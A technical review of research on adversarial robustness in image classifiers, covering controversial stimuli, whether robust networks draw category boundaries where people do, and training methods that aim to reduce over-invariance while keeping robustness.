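Most metamers from the late layers of ordinary networks seem to be noise-like. Feather and colleagues looked for patterns in people's wrong answers and found no reliable ones for these layers, as expected if people were guessing. The improvement from adversarial training may therefore be largely a reduction in the number of meaningless images. A network could improve in this way and still become worse at detecting when one digit changes into another.

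The naming task cannot fully separate the two failures, because participants had to click on an icon even when they recognised nothing. A "none of these" button and a confidence rating would help. The search also starts from noise, so it is unlikely to produce a clear picture of some other object. This makes the task poorly suited to finding the kind of error that the redrawn digits revealed.

Level Set Traversal, which changes a picture to look more like a different object, is closer to a photographic version of the digit test, but nobody asked people to name the final pictures.

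## Do robust classifiers draw category boundaries where people do?

Robust networks and people often disagree about pictures that people classify consistently. The evidence comes from controversial stimuli, which are pictures designed so that two networks confidently give them different labels. At least one of the two networks must therefore draw the category boundary in a different place from people. Many metamers, by contrast, look like noise to people, so they show that a network has discarded too much information but not where it divides one category from another.

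### Two networks and at least one mistake

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced the method to find out which networks classify pictures most like people do. Ordinary test pictures are of little use for this, because good networks give nearly all of them the same labels. The researchers therefore searched for pictures on which two networks disagree. To make network A output 3 and network B output 7, for example, the search looks for a picture x with a high value of

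c(x) = min( pA(3 | x), pB(7 | x) )

where pA(3 | x) is the probability that A gives to the digit 3. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two probabilities, the score is high only if both networks are confident. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels by gradient ascent. The version the researchers used also requires each network to reject the other's digit, and they kept pictures that scored at least 0.75.

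People then report what they see. Network B is wrong if they see a 3, network A is wrong if they see a 7, and both are wrong if they see no digit. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte says that he and his colleagues usually find that all their current models are wrong.

Controversial stimuli can test networks without assuming, as standard robustness tests do, that every picture in the epsilon ball keeps its label. The networks disagree about each picture, so at least one must be wrong, and people then judge which. Golan and colleagues called robustness within a ball a simple surrogate for human judgment, and they cited digits redrawn by hand as a case in which it fails.

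### Digits and small photographs

In the first experiment, 30 people saw 720 controversial digits and 100 ordinary ones, and rated how likely each picture was to contain each of the ten digits. The controversial digits came from pairs drawn from nine MNIST networks. The second experiment used seven CIFAR-10 networks and 60 people. Each half of the group saw a different set of 420 controversial pictures and 60 photographs. The researchers correlated each network's probabilities with each person's ratings.

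| Networks | Correlation on controversial pictures | Correlation on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four without adversarial training | 0.43 to 0.50 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, l-infinity | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, l2 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, three without adversarial training | 0.16 to 0.21 | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, l-infinity | 0.34 | 0.70 |
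| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, l2 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

On controversial digits, l-infinity training did not clearly improve agreement with people, while l2 training improved it modestly. On CIFAR-10, both robust networks matched people much better than the ordinary networks did. When a robust network and an ordinary one classified a picture differently, people tended to agree with the robust one.

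This preference may have more to do with the ordinary network's faults than with the robust network's merits. Golan and colleagues noted that small changes easily alter an ordinary network's answer, so almost any starting picture has a controversial one nearby. When the search compares an ordinary network with a robust one, a faint pattern should be enough to produce the target answer in the ordinary network, while the robust one requires a visible change. The finished picture would then mostly show the robust network's target, and people would agree with that network. This comparison exposes the ordinary network's oversensitivity but hardly tests whether the robust network ignores changes that people notice.

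On ordinary photographs, the robust CIFAR-10 networks matched people less well than the others did. They also misclassified 13% and 18% of the test pictures, compared with 4% to 7% for the three ordinary networks. A hybrid network that learned to model the pictures as well as classify them matched people about as well as the robust ones did on controversial pictures (0.35) and better on photographs (0.83).

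*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports that the pictures on which pairs of robust networks disagreed were often unrecognisable. Like Borji's noise pictures, these reveal a fault but provide little evidence about the boundary between two categories, because a classifier is trained to tell frogs from lorries, not from meaningless patterns.

### Searching through a picture generator

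To get pictures that people could classify, the researchers behind *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, who include Golan, stopped changing pixels directly. They searched only among pictures that an image generator, BigGAN, can produce. BigGAN learned from ImageNet photographs to turn 128 random numbers and a set of class weights into a picture. The search works as follows:

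1. Choose two robust networks and give each a different target class, such as "lion" for network A and "container ship" for network B.
2. Start with 128 random numbers and two equal scores that tell the generator how to mix the two classes.
3. Make 22 random variations of these 130 numbers, generate a picture from each, and run both networks on it.
4. Give each picture a loss, which is low when both networks are confident in their targets:

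   L = −log pA(lion | x) − log pB(container ship | x)

5. Shift the 130 numbers towards the variations with the lowest loss, adjust how widely to vary them, and repeat from step 3 for up to 500 rounds.

The loss is 0.21 if both networks give their targets a probability of 0.9, but 2.3 if one gives its target a probability of 1 and the other only 0.1. A low loss therefore requires a high target probability from both networks. The search uses an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES, which needs no gradients, so gradients that mislead an attacker don't protect a network from it.

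The four networks were two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All were adversarially trained at the standard ImageNet bound of 4/255, and their robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. The eight classes were four animals (indigo bird, tailed frog, golden retriever and lion) and four vehicles (container ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane). For each combination of the six network pairs and 56 ordered pairs of target classes, the researchers ran at least eight searches and kept the three most controversial pictures, for a total of 1,008.

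Sixty people took part online, not counting four who were excluded because they failed checks for careless answers. Each judged 168 of the pictures, so every picture received ten judgments. Participants chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They had no time limit and did not know that the two labels came from networks.

### Why half the answers matched

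On pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, each network matched individual people's answers about half the time (51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B). People agreed with one another far more often. The majority answer of nine people who saw a picture matched the tenth person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, depending on which network's pictures were used. These figures are the lower estimates of the human noise ceiling, the best score a network could reach given how much people differ.

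The networks scored low even on pictures that people found unambiguous. When all ten people classified a picture the same way, the networks gave the same answer 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their answers, while the majority of the other participants matched at least 92.6%.

However, the experiment's design guarantees an average of 50%. On every picture, one network rates "lion" higher and the other rates "container ship" higher, and the participant has to choose one of the two. Each answer therefore matches exactly one network, so the two networks' scores add up to 100%. Since all four networks appear in equally many pictures, their average is 50% whatever people answer. The four published figures do average 50.0%.

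The design doesn't determine how the matches are divided among the four networks. The researchers showed this by simulating participants whose answers were based on one network's preferences, using each network in turn. They added enough randomness that the simulated participants disagreed with one another about as often as the real ones did. The network used to generate the answers matched 85.5% to 87.9% of them on its own targeted pictures, so the other three networks would have to average about 38%.

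With real people, however, none of the four networks was clearly closer to their answers than the others. Within pairs, each network matched between 42.1% and 57.9% of the answers, and no split differed significantly from even.

The scores near 50% don't measure how badly the networks are misaligned. Suppose two networks each agreed with people on 99.9% of the pictures that BigGAN can make, and erred on different ones. The search returns only pictures on which the networks disagree, so it would find just these rare errors, about half from each network. Both would score around 50%, as two poor networks would. The search does establish that the errors exist. It found disagreements for every pair of networks and every pair of classes, even a lion and a ship, and people disagreed with each network on about half of its 504 pictures.

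A second measure also counts the strength of each preference. The researchers ranked the pictures a participant saw by how strongly the network preferred one label over the other, and ranked them again by the participant's confidence. Each rank r got a plus sign for one label and a minus sign for the other. For n pictures, the score is

S = (sum of r_network × r_person) / (1² + 2² + … + n²)

The score runs from −1 to 1. For example, a network and a person might rank three pictures in the same order by strength of preference. If they choose different labels only for the picture with the weakest preference, the score is (9 + 4 − 1)/14, or 0.86. If they differ only on the picture with the strongest preference, it is (−9 + 4 + 1)/14, or −0.29. The simple agreement rate is two out of three in both cases.

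This score has no fixed average across a pair of networks, so both can score above zero if each prefers its own label more strongly on the pictures where people agree with it. The two convolutional networks scored above zero (0.10 for ResNet-101 and 0.15 for ConvNeXt-L), while the transformers' scores were not reliably different from zero. People's answers predicted one another with a score of at least 0.74 across all the pictures. The convolutional networks' preferences therefore only weakly predict what people see.

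### Networks that the search did not target

The researchers also tested each network on the pictures designed so that two of the other three networks would classify them differently. They then tested 17 other robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench, which had not been used to make the pictures, on all 1,008.

| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A targeted network and a person | 48.6% to 51.3% |
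| The same four networks, on pictures made for other pairs, and a person | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| One of the 17 further networks and a person | 60.7% to 73.2%, average 67.3% |
| Two robust networks | 67.2% |
| Two people | 81.3% |

These results are stronger evidence than the scores near 50%, because the design allowed all 17 networks to agree with people as often as people agree with one another. None of the networks agreed with people that often. On average, a network and a person disagreed on 33% of the answers, while two people disagreed on 19%, a gap of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0).

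The search exploited the peculiarities of two networks, but nobody designed pictures to exploit those of a particular participant. The researchers acknowledged that people might have similar hidden weaknesses.

Some evidence suggests that they do. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated digits near networks' decision boundaries, using an image generator to keep them natural-looking. They collected answers from 246 people, who disagreed about more than half of the digits. Wei and colleagues then adjusted networks to imitate individual participants and used pairs of these networks to design digits that the two matching participants would classify differently. The new digits produced disagreement more often than a random baseline did. A person targeted by such digits would also seem to disagree with other people unusually often, so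 it makes sense to compare people and networks that the images were not designed to target.

The higher agreement of untargeted networks suggests that many of the errors are specific to one network, as with metamers. Robust networks and people would presumably agree much more than 67.3% of the time on ordinary photographs. Two robust networks disagree on each of the 1,008 pictures used here, and the 17 others had similar training and may share some of their weaknesses.

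More robust networks did not agree with people more often. The researchers tested whether both measures of agreement correlated with robust accuracy, accuracy on unaltered pictures and size across the 17 networks. The six rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant. With 17 networks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.49 to be significant even without correcting for multiple tests, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. But it found no evidence that networks ranked higher on RobustBench have categories closer to people's.

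### Keeping a label too long or dropping it too soon

All the networks in this experiment had adversarial training, so we can't tell from it whether that training moved their boundaries towards people's or away from them. Testing this would require versions of the same networks without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 results of Golan and colleagues suggest that such versions would do worse, but the networks in that study were much smaller and the pictures came from a different search.

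The networks were also all trained against the same threat model, l-infinity changes of up to 4/255. Training with another norm might give different results, as it did for digits, where the l2 network matched people better than the l-infinity one. The researchers had only one trained copy of each network, so they couldn't separate the effects of its design from random variation between training runs.

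Disagreement between people and a network is not enough to identify over-invariance. Suppose a series of generated pictures changes gradually from a frog at 0 to a race car at 1. People switch from "frog" to "race car" at 0.5, but a network switches at 0.3, so at 0.4 people see a frog and the network outputs "race car".

The network is over-invariant if the starting picture was the race car and oversensitive if it was the frog. Jacobsen and colleagues pointed out that the two faults differ only in the starting picture when the change can be any size.

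The experiment with controversial stimuli shows that the networks' boundaries are in the wrong place, so each network must keep some labels too long when a picture crosses from one category to the other. But because the search for each stimulus begins with random numbers instead of an existing picture, the experiment can't show how large a change the network misses, or whether over-invariance is more common than oversensitivity. The digit experiments could address this because they began with a known digit and limited the size of the change.

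These results are consistent with the networks' robustness scores, because the researchers did not restrict the generated pictures to ones close to training photographs. The results are also consistent with the steering experiments, which require only a partial match between networks and people.

### Are more human-like networks more robust?

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, examined the reverse question of whether networks that resemble human or animal vision resist attacks better. They tested 118 networks from Brain-Score, a public library that compares artificial networks with biological vision. Its 106 benchmarks are of three types. Neural benchmarks compare a network's activations with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's, and engineering benchmarks measure how well it copes with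 distorted or unfamiliar pictures.

Hoak and colleagues attacked every network with AutoAttack at l-infinity sizes of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. They then measured how much of the variation in robust accuracy the networks' average benchmark scores explained.

| Type of benchmark | Largest share of variation explained | Attack sizes with a significant relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | All three |
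| Behavioural | 7.1% | Smallest only |
| Engineering | 27% | Two smallest |

Average similarity to biological vision is thus a poor guide to robustness. The strongest of the three relationships is with the engineering benchmarks, which have the least to do with resembling people. On many individual behavioural benchmarks, networks that behaved more like people tended to have lower robust accuracy at the two larger attack sizes.

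The individual benchmarks that best predicted robustness concerned texture and shape. Two compare networks with neural responses to natural textures in early visual areas. Others use pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and count how often the network classifies them by shape. Hoak and colleagues summarised these benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture over shape, but the second group gives higher scores for choosing shape, so a positive correlation there means that networks that rely on shape tend to be more robust. This fits *An Extended Study of Human-Like Behavior Under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, 2023), which describes adversarial training as shifting bias from texture towards shape.

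With 106 benchmarks and three attack sizes, the analysis involves 318 correlations, so some would look strong by chance. Several of the strongest concern the same property, which makes chance a less likely explanation for those.

These correlations mostly describe differences among networks without standard adversarial training, since few of the 118 have names that mark them as robust. The attacks were also mild. Hoak and colleagues chose small perturbations to spread out the networks' scores, because larger ones would have pushed many scores towards zero. Their largest attack was a quarter of the 4/255 bound used to train the 21 robust networks in the controversial-stimulus experiment.

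## What reduces over-invariance, and at what cost?

Researchers have reduced over-invariance in digit classifiers by randomising details that should not affect the answer, and by training on redrawn digits with their new labels. Both remedies make the classifiers somewhat less robust to ordinary attacks. For photographs, several methods address related faults, but researchers tested them only for accuracy on unaltered and attacked pictures, which does not show whether a network responds to more of the changes that people notice.

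### Randomising what should not matter

An overly-robust feature predicts the label only because the dataset is tidy. In Tramèr and colleagues' toy task, cleaning the data makes a misleading number match the true label almost every time. If that number is replaced with a coin flip in every training example, a classifier that relies on it is right only half the time, however robust it is. The classifier must then learn to use the number that defines the label. This is a form of data augmentation, which randomly changes training inputs in ways that should not affect the answer.

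For digits, Tramèr and colleagues used small rotations and shifts, and tested for over-invariance directly on the redrawn pictures. The networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still agreed less often than an undefended network did.

Reducing over-invariance also lowered robust accuracy at large perturbation radii. Tramèr and colleagues expected this, because scoring well at those radii requires a network to keep the original label even on images where people would consider it wrong.

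Augmentation works only if someone knows in advance which variations are irrelevant. Rotations and shifts were an obvious choice here because the algorithm that redrew the digits also used them to align one digit with another. The benefit might be smaller for images made another way.

### Training on redrawn digits

Rauter and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, adding redrawn digits to the training set. They used the 500 pictures that ten people had labelled and gave each its most common label. They then tested the networks on the hand-made digits of Tramèr and colleagues.

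| Training | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy under PGD at 0.3 | Agreement with people on hand-made digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then redrawn digits | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then redrawn digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, then both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training the network on the redrawn digits after adversarial training removed much of its robustness. Mixing redrawn digits with adversarial examples in every round worked better. Compared with adversarial training alone, the mixture lowered robust accuracy by 10 points and raised agreement with people by 13 points, more than half of the agreement lost through adversarial training.

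Whether this is a good exchange depends on which attacks a network will face. If a share ψ of the attacks are redrawn digits and the rest are PGD attacks, the combined score is

ψ × (agreement with people) + (1 − ψ) × (robust accuracy)

By this measure, the mixture is the best of the five when ψ is between 0.43 and 0.90. Adversarial training alone does better below that range, and ordinary training does better above it.

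The results also fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds, the mixed network had 87% robust accuracy, almost as high as the adversarially trained network's, and 76% agreement with people, which was much higher. Rauter and colleagues suggested stopping training early to get such results. But they found this point by looking at the test scores, so the result needs to be confirmed on new pictures.

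Human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network on the generating algorithm's labels instead, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9% and its agreement with people to 25.9%. Collecting ten human labels for each of 500 pictures took 5,000 judgments, even for a very simple dataset. However, other researchers can reuse the pictures because they don't depend on the network.

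Such examples are easier to create in text, because replacing a word with its opposite often reverses a sentence's meaning. In *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022), Chen, Ji and Evans call oversensitivity "fickleness" and over-invariance "obstinacy". They found that standard adversarial training against fickleness can make a text classifier more obstinate. Their remedy uses contrastive learning to move the classifier's representation of a sentence towards that of a version with the same meaning and away from that of a version with a different meaning. This made classifiers more resistant to both faults when judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences are paraphrases.

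### Softer targets for large perturbations

Adversarial training on photographs generates new images in every round, so people can't label them all. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) looked for automatic substitutes for human labels. They wanted CIFAR-10 networks to withstand changes of up to 16/255, twice the standard bound, but only when the changes don't alter the label a person would give.

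Doubling the training radius in standard PGD training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%. Addepalli and colleagues attributed the drop to contradictory training targets. In their example, an attack of size 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer, but the model is still trained to label it "frog".

Their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, gradually increases the size of the attacks. It uses standard targets until the size reaches 12/255, three-quarters of the way through training. After that, it alternates between two kinds of training step:

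- One step uses an attack that may change what people see. It computes a large perturbation δ′, cuts it back to the current limit, and trains the network towards a blend of two of its own predictions, αf(x) + (1 − α)f(x + δ′).
- The other step uses an attack that should leave the object recognisable. The attack tries to fool the network but incurs a penalty for perceptual distance (LPIPS) from the original. The target is the network's prediction for the original picture.

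For example, suppose the network gives the original picture a 90% probability of "frog" and 5% of "deer", and gives the heavily altered one 30% and 60%. With α = 0.8, the target for the intermediate picture is 78% "frog" and 16% "deer". The network learns to be less certain but still answers "frog", so it is still over-invariant if people already see a deer. With these predictions, "deer" would have a higher target probability than "frog" only if α were below about 0.26.

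The method also uses the network in place of human judgment. The network's prediction replaces the human label, and a weight-averaged copy supplies the features for the perceptual distance. Addepalli and colleagues chose that copy because the usual LPIPS network could not separate harmless changes from those that alter the object. But if the network is insensitive to some part of a deer, changing that part will affect neither the prediction nor the distance. The method is therefore least able to correct the over-invariance that the network already has.

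The comparison below is with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a strong earlier method on which Addepalli and colleagues built theirs.

| Network and method | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free attacks, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-18, Oracle-Aligned | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% | 22.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% | 23.1% |
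| WideResNet-34-10, Oracle-Aligned | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% | 26.6% |

The new method did better under every attack, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues put most weight on attacks that don't use gradients, because these rarely make one object look like another. The last column is harder to interpret because a network can score higher there either by resisting meaningless changes or by keeping a label that no longer fits the picture.

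Removing both the blended targets and the perceptual penalty from the ResNet-18 version lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 80.2% to 77.2%, but raised its accuracy under a strong gradient-based attack of size 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9%. So the two components make the network change its answer more often under large attacks, as intended. Without human labels for the attacked pictures, we can't tell whether it changes its answer on the same pictures as people do.

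Addepalli and colleagues also noticed that attacks can change the apparent object at a smaller radius in low-contrast pictures. Their method's advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast pictures, where large attacks usually leave the object recognisable. Contrast might therefore help set a separate training radius for each picture. However, they judged the link between contrast and radius from examples, and did not measure how far a picture must change before its label does. They also assumed that all changes within 8/255 are imperceptible, which the invalid benchmark pictures found later contradict.

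### Moving the boundary back

A network that must withstand changes of 8/255 needs a margin only slightly larger than that. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training increases the margin more than is warranted along certain adversarial directions, and argued that this lowers accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that more pictures have excessive margins as the training radius grows, especially pictures near the boundary. To reduce these margins, it proposes pushing the boundary back slightly during training.

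Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), the method of Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, adds a second altered picture for each training picture x. If x′ is the usual adversarial example, the helper is

x_helper = x + 2(x′ − x)

So if an attack changes a pixel by 8 steps, the helper changes it by 16. Training still uses the original label for x′ but assigns the helper a different label, using a second network trained only on unaltered pictures. If the network being trained learns both labels, its decision boundary must lie between x′ and the helper.

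HAT reduces excessive margins, which are not the same as over-invariance. A margin of 16/255 around an image of a frog is larger than the threat model requires, but if people still see a frog throughout that margin, the network's label should stay the same. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe the added helper examples as wrongly labelled. Where people would still give a helper example its original label, HAT trains the network to respond to a change that people ignore. HAT also adjusts the boundary only along directions that an attack finds. The redrawn digits exposed insensitivity along directions that matter to people, which an attack may never find.

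Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that HAT notably improves accuracy without a loss of robustness. In later figures collected by Wang and colleagues for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, HAT is more accurate than standard PGD training on unaltered images (59.2% versus 56.6%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (23.8% versus 25.0%). The two results come from different training set-ups, so the small loss of robustness may not be due to HAT itself.

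### A definition that lets the answer change

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the standard objective enforces too much invariance. Suppose the correct probability of "cat" is 90% for a picture x and 60% for a nearby picture x′, which is harder to make out. Standard adversarial training uses the probabilities for x as the target throughout the ball around x, so it penalizes a network for giving the correct 60% at x′ instead of 90%.

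They proposed replacing this local invariance with local equivariance, which means that the prediction should change as the correct answer changes. Their self-consistent robust error, SCORE, is

average over x of ( max over x′ in the ball of D( p(y | x′), f(x′) ) )

where p(y | x′) is the correct probability of each label for x′, f(x′) is the network's prediction, and D measures the difference between them. The standard robust error has p(y | x) in place of p(y | x′). Under the new definition, a network that always gives the correct probabilities has no error.

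Nobody knows the correct probabilities for every altered picture, and the attempt by Pang and colleagues to estimate how they change gave results too noisy to train on. They therefore proved a relation between the two errors. If D is a true distance, then

|R_standard − C| ≤ R_SCORE ≤ R_standard + C

Here C measures how much the correct probabilities vary within a ball, and it doesn't depend on the network. Reducing the standard error helps at first, because it lowers the upper limit on the SCORE error. Once the standard error falls below C, the lower limit starts to rise. In the paper's one-dimensional example, C was about 0.12. If training reduced the standard error to 0.02, the SCORE error would be at least 0.10, and the network's predictions would vary less within a ball than the correct probabilities do.

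In practice, Pang and colleagues kept the original labels as targets and replaced the usual loss with squared error. The usual loss grows without limit as a network's probability for the original label approaches zero, whereas squared error can't exceed 2, which weakens the pressure to fit extreme cases. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, squared error with clipping raised accuracy on unaltered images from 81.5% to 83.8% and robust accuracy from 49.1% to 49.6%.

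The practical method has no information about which changes alter an object, so it can't teach the network to switch labels at the right point. The evaluation wouldn't show whether the network did so either. Pang and colleagues assumed that the most probable correct label stays the same throughout the ball, though its probability may vary. Under that assumption, their test is identical to standard robust accuracy, which penalises a network for switching labels even when the correct label has changed.

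### Newer methods and higher scores

Wang and colleagues developed a related idea in 2026. They argued that a network can keep its label under an attack while its internal representation still changes. Ideally, half the perturbation should move the representation half as far:

h(x + ½Δ) − h(x) = ½ ( h(x + Δ) − h(x) )

where h gives the activations in a layer and Δ is the full perturbation. Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training, approximates this goal. It makes two randomly altered versions of a picture, attacks both and blends the results. It then trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches a blend of its predictions for the two versions before the attack. It also uses weaker attacks on pictures near the decision boundary.

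On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, this method has 58.5% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 25.7% under AutoAttack. HAT is slightly more accurate on unaltered pictures, but its average of the two scores is lower. A version that Wang and colleagues built on another recent method reaches 82.8% and 51.7% on CIFAR-10. Both scores are higher than those of the smaller of the Oracle-Aligned networks, which is about the same size.

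Larger networks and more data have raised robust accuracy much further. On CIFAR-10, the best networks from Addepalli et al. and Pang et al. reached 58.0% and 63.7% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson et al. later reached 73.71% with far more synthetic training images.

We can infer little about over-invariance from these gains. Robust Alignment might preserve information that standard adversarial training discards, which could make a network's metamers easier to recognise. But it still requires the same label throughout the ball, and Wang and colleagues report only accuracy on unaltered and attacked pictures. Balasubramanian and colleagues examined how far a HAT network's confidence extends between photographs and found no improvement over other robust networks.

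### Making a network use more of the evidence

Over-invariance also occurs without adversarial training, so some remedies change the basic loss or the type of classifier. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) blamed the standard cross-entropy loss, which does not train a network to use other clues once one clue is enough to classify every training picture.

Their alternative, the independence cross-entropy loss, needs an invertible network, whose outputs consist of logits s and nuisance variables n. A second classifier tries to read the label from n. The main network learns to predict the label from s while making the second classifier fail:

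min over the network, max over the second classifier, of ( −log p(y | s) + log q(y | n) )

where p and q are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the correct label y. Because the network is invertible, it can't discard information about the digit. If that information must not remain in the nuisance variables, it has to move into the logits. A further term in the loss encourages the two sets of outputs to be independent.

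Jacobsen and colleagues tested the new loss by again combining one digit's logits with another's nuisance variables. After ordinary training, this swap could turn almost any digit into any other, but after training with the new loss it changed only the digit's style. This tested over-invariance directly, although they relied on printed examples rather than a panel of labellers.

They also made two datasets with planted clues. The position of a single added pixel revealed the digit in one, and the background texture revealed it in the other. At test time they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random, so a network that had ignored the digit's shape would fail.

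| Network and loss | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues highlighted improvements of about 38 and 28 points over the ResNet. When the invertible design was held fixed, the new loss reduced errors by 22 and 14 points. The remaining errors were large. How much the method reduces robustness is also unknown, because Jacobsen and colleagues did not report accuracy under ordinary adversarial attacks, as Rauter and colleagues noted.

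An ordinary classifier needs only the clues that separate the classes, whereas a generative classifier measures how well each class explains the whole picture. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) used text-to-image generators as classifiers. They added noise to a picture, had the generator remove it under each possible label, and chose the label that gave the most accurate reconstruction. When pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a classifier based on the generator Imagen labeled them by shape 99% of the time, much as people do. The generators' mistakes also resembled people's more closely than earlier models' mistakes did. These results suggest more human-like vision, but the tests did not include small changes that turn one object into another.

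Such a test exists for digits, and the generative classifiers did poorly on it. ABS, Schott and colleagues' network that models each digit separately, agreed with people on only 14% of the relabelled l-infinity pictures at 0.3 and 18% at 0.4, compared with 33% and 51% for the undefended network. Binary-ABS, which also rounds pixels to black or white, had 60% robust accuracy at 0.4 but agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled pictures of that size. Rounding may explain part of that failure, but it can't explain the poor result for ABS, which doesn't round. So modelling the whole picture doesn't always prevent over-invariance, though modern image generators might do better than these small digit models.

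### What a test for over-invariance must include

Taken literally, the definition of Pang and colleagues points to a suitable measure. With O as the human label and ⊥ for pictures that people can't classify, the error at radius ε is the share of pictures x for which

some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has O(x′) ≠ ⊥ and f(x′) ≠ O(x′)

This measure counts a network as wrong if it changes its answer when people don't, or keeps its answer when people change theirs. Standard robust accuracy uses the original label in place of O(x′), the label people give the perturbed input, so it misses the second kind of error.

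Researchers can't collect human labels for every picture in a ball, but they can search for likely errors and ask people about those. People need to label the altered picture itself, without any assumption about which object it should show, and be able to answer that they see no object. They also need to see pictures on which the network kept its answer, because relabelling only successful attacks can show that a benchmark is unfair to a network but can't reveal over-invariance.

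An attack that follows the tested network's gradient tends to miss changes that the network ignores. Redrawing pictures by hand or with an independent algorithm avoids this problem and lets researchers test every network on the same ones.

Researchers should report the two kinds of error separately, because a network can do well on one and fail on the other. In Rauter and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary network agreed with people most often on redrawn digits but had no robustness to PGD. They recommended that researchers working on defences also report results on invariance adversarial examples, a problem they considered widely neglected.

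Testing at a single radius can also mislead. Hand editing changed people's answers for 26% of digits at a radius of 0.3 (the automated method changed 21%) and for 88% at 0.4, so keeping the original label is usually right at 0.3 but usually wrong at 0.4. Tests beyond the training radius are also necessary, because networks trained at 0.2 were over-invariant to changes of 0.3 or more.

Comparisons between radii need some care. The PGD-trained digit network matched people's labels on none of the relabelled pictures at a radius of 0.3 but on 16% at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues explained that if two changes both make people see a new digit, the smaller one is less likely to change a network's label.
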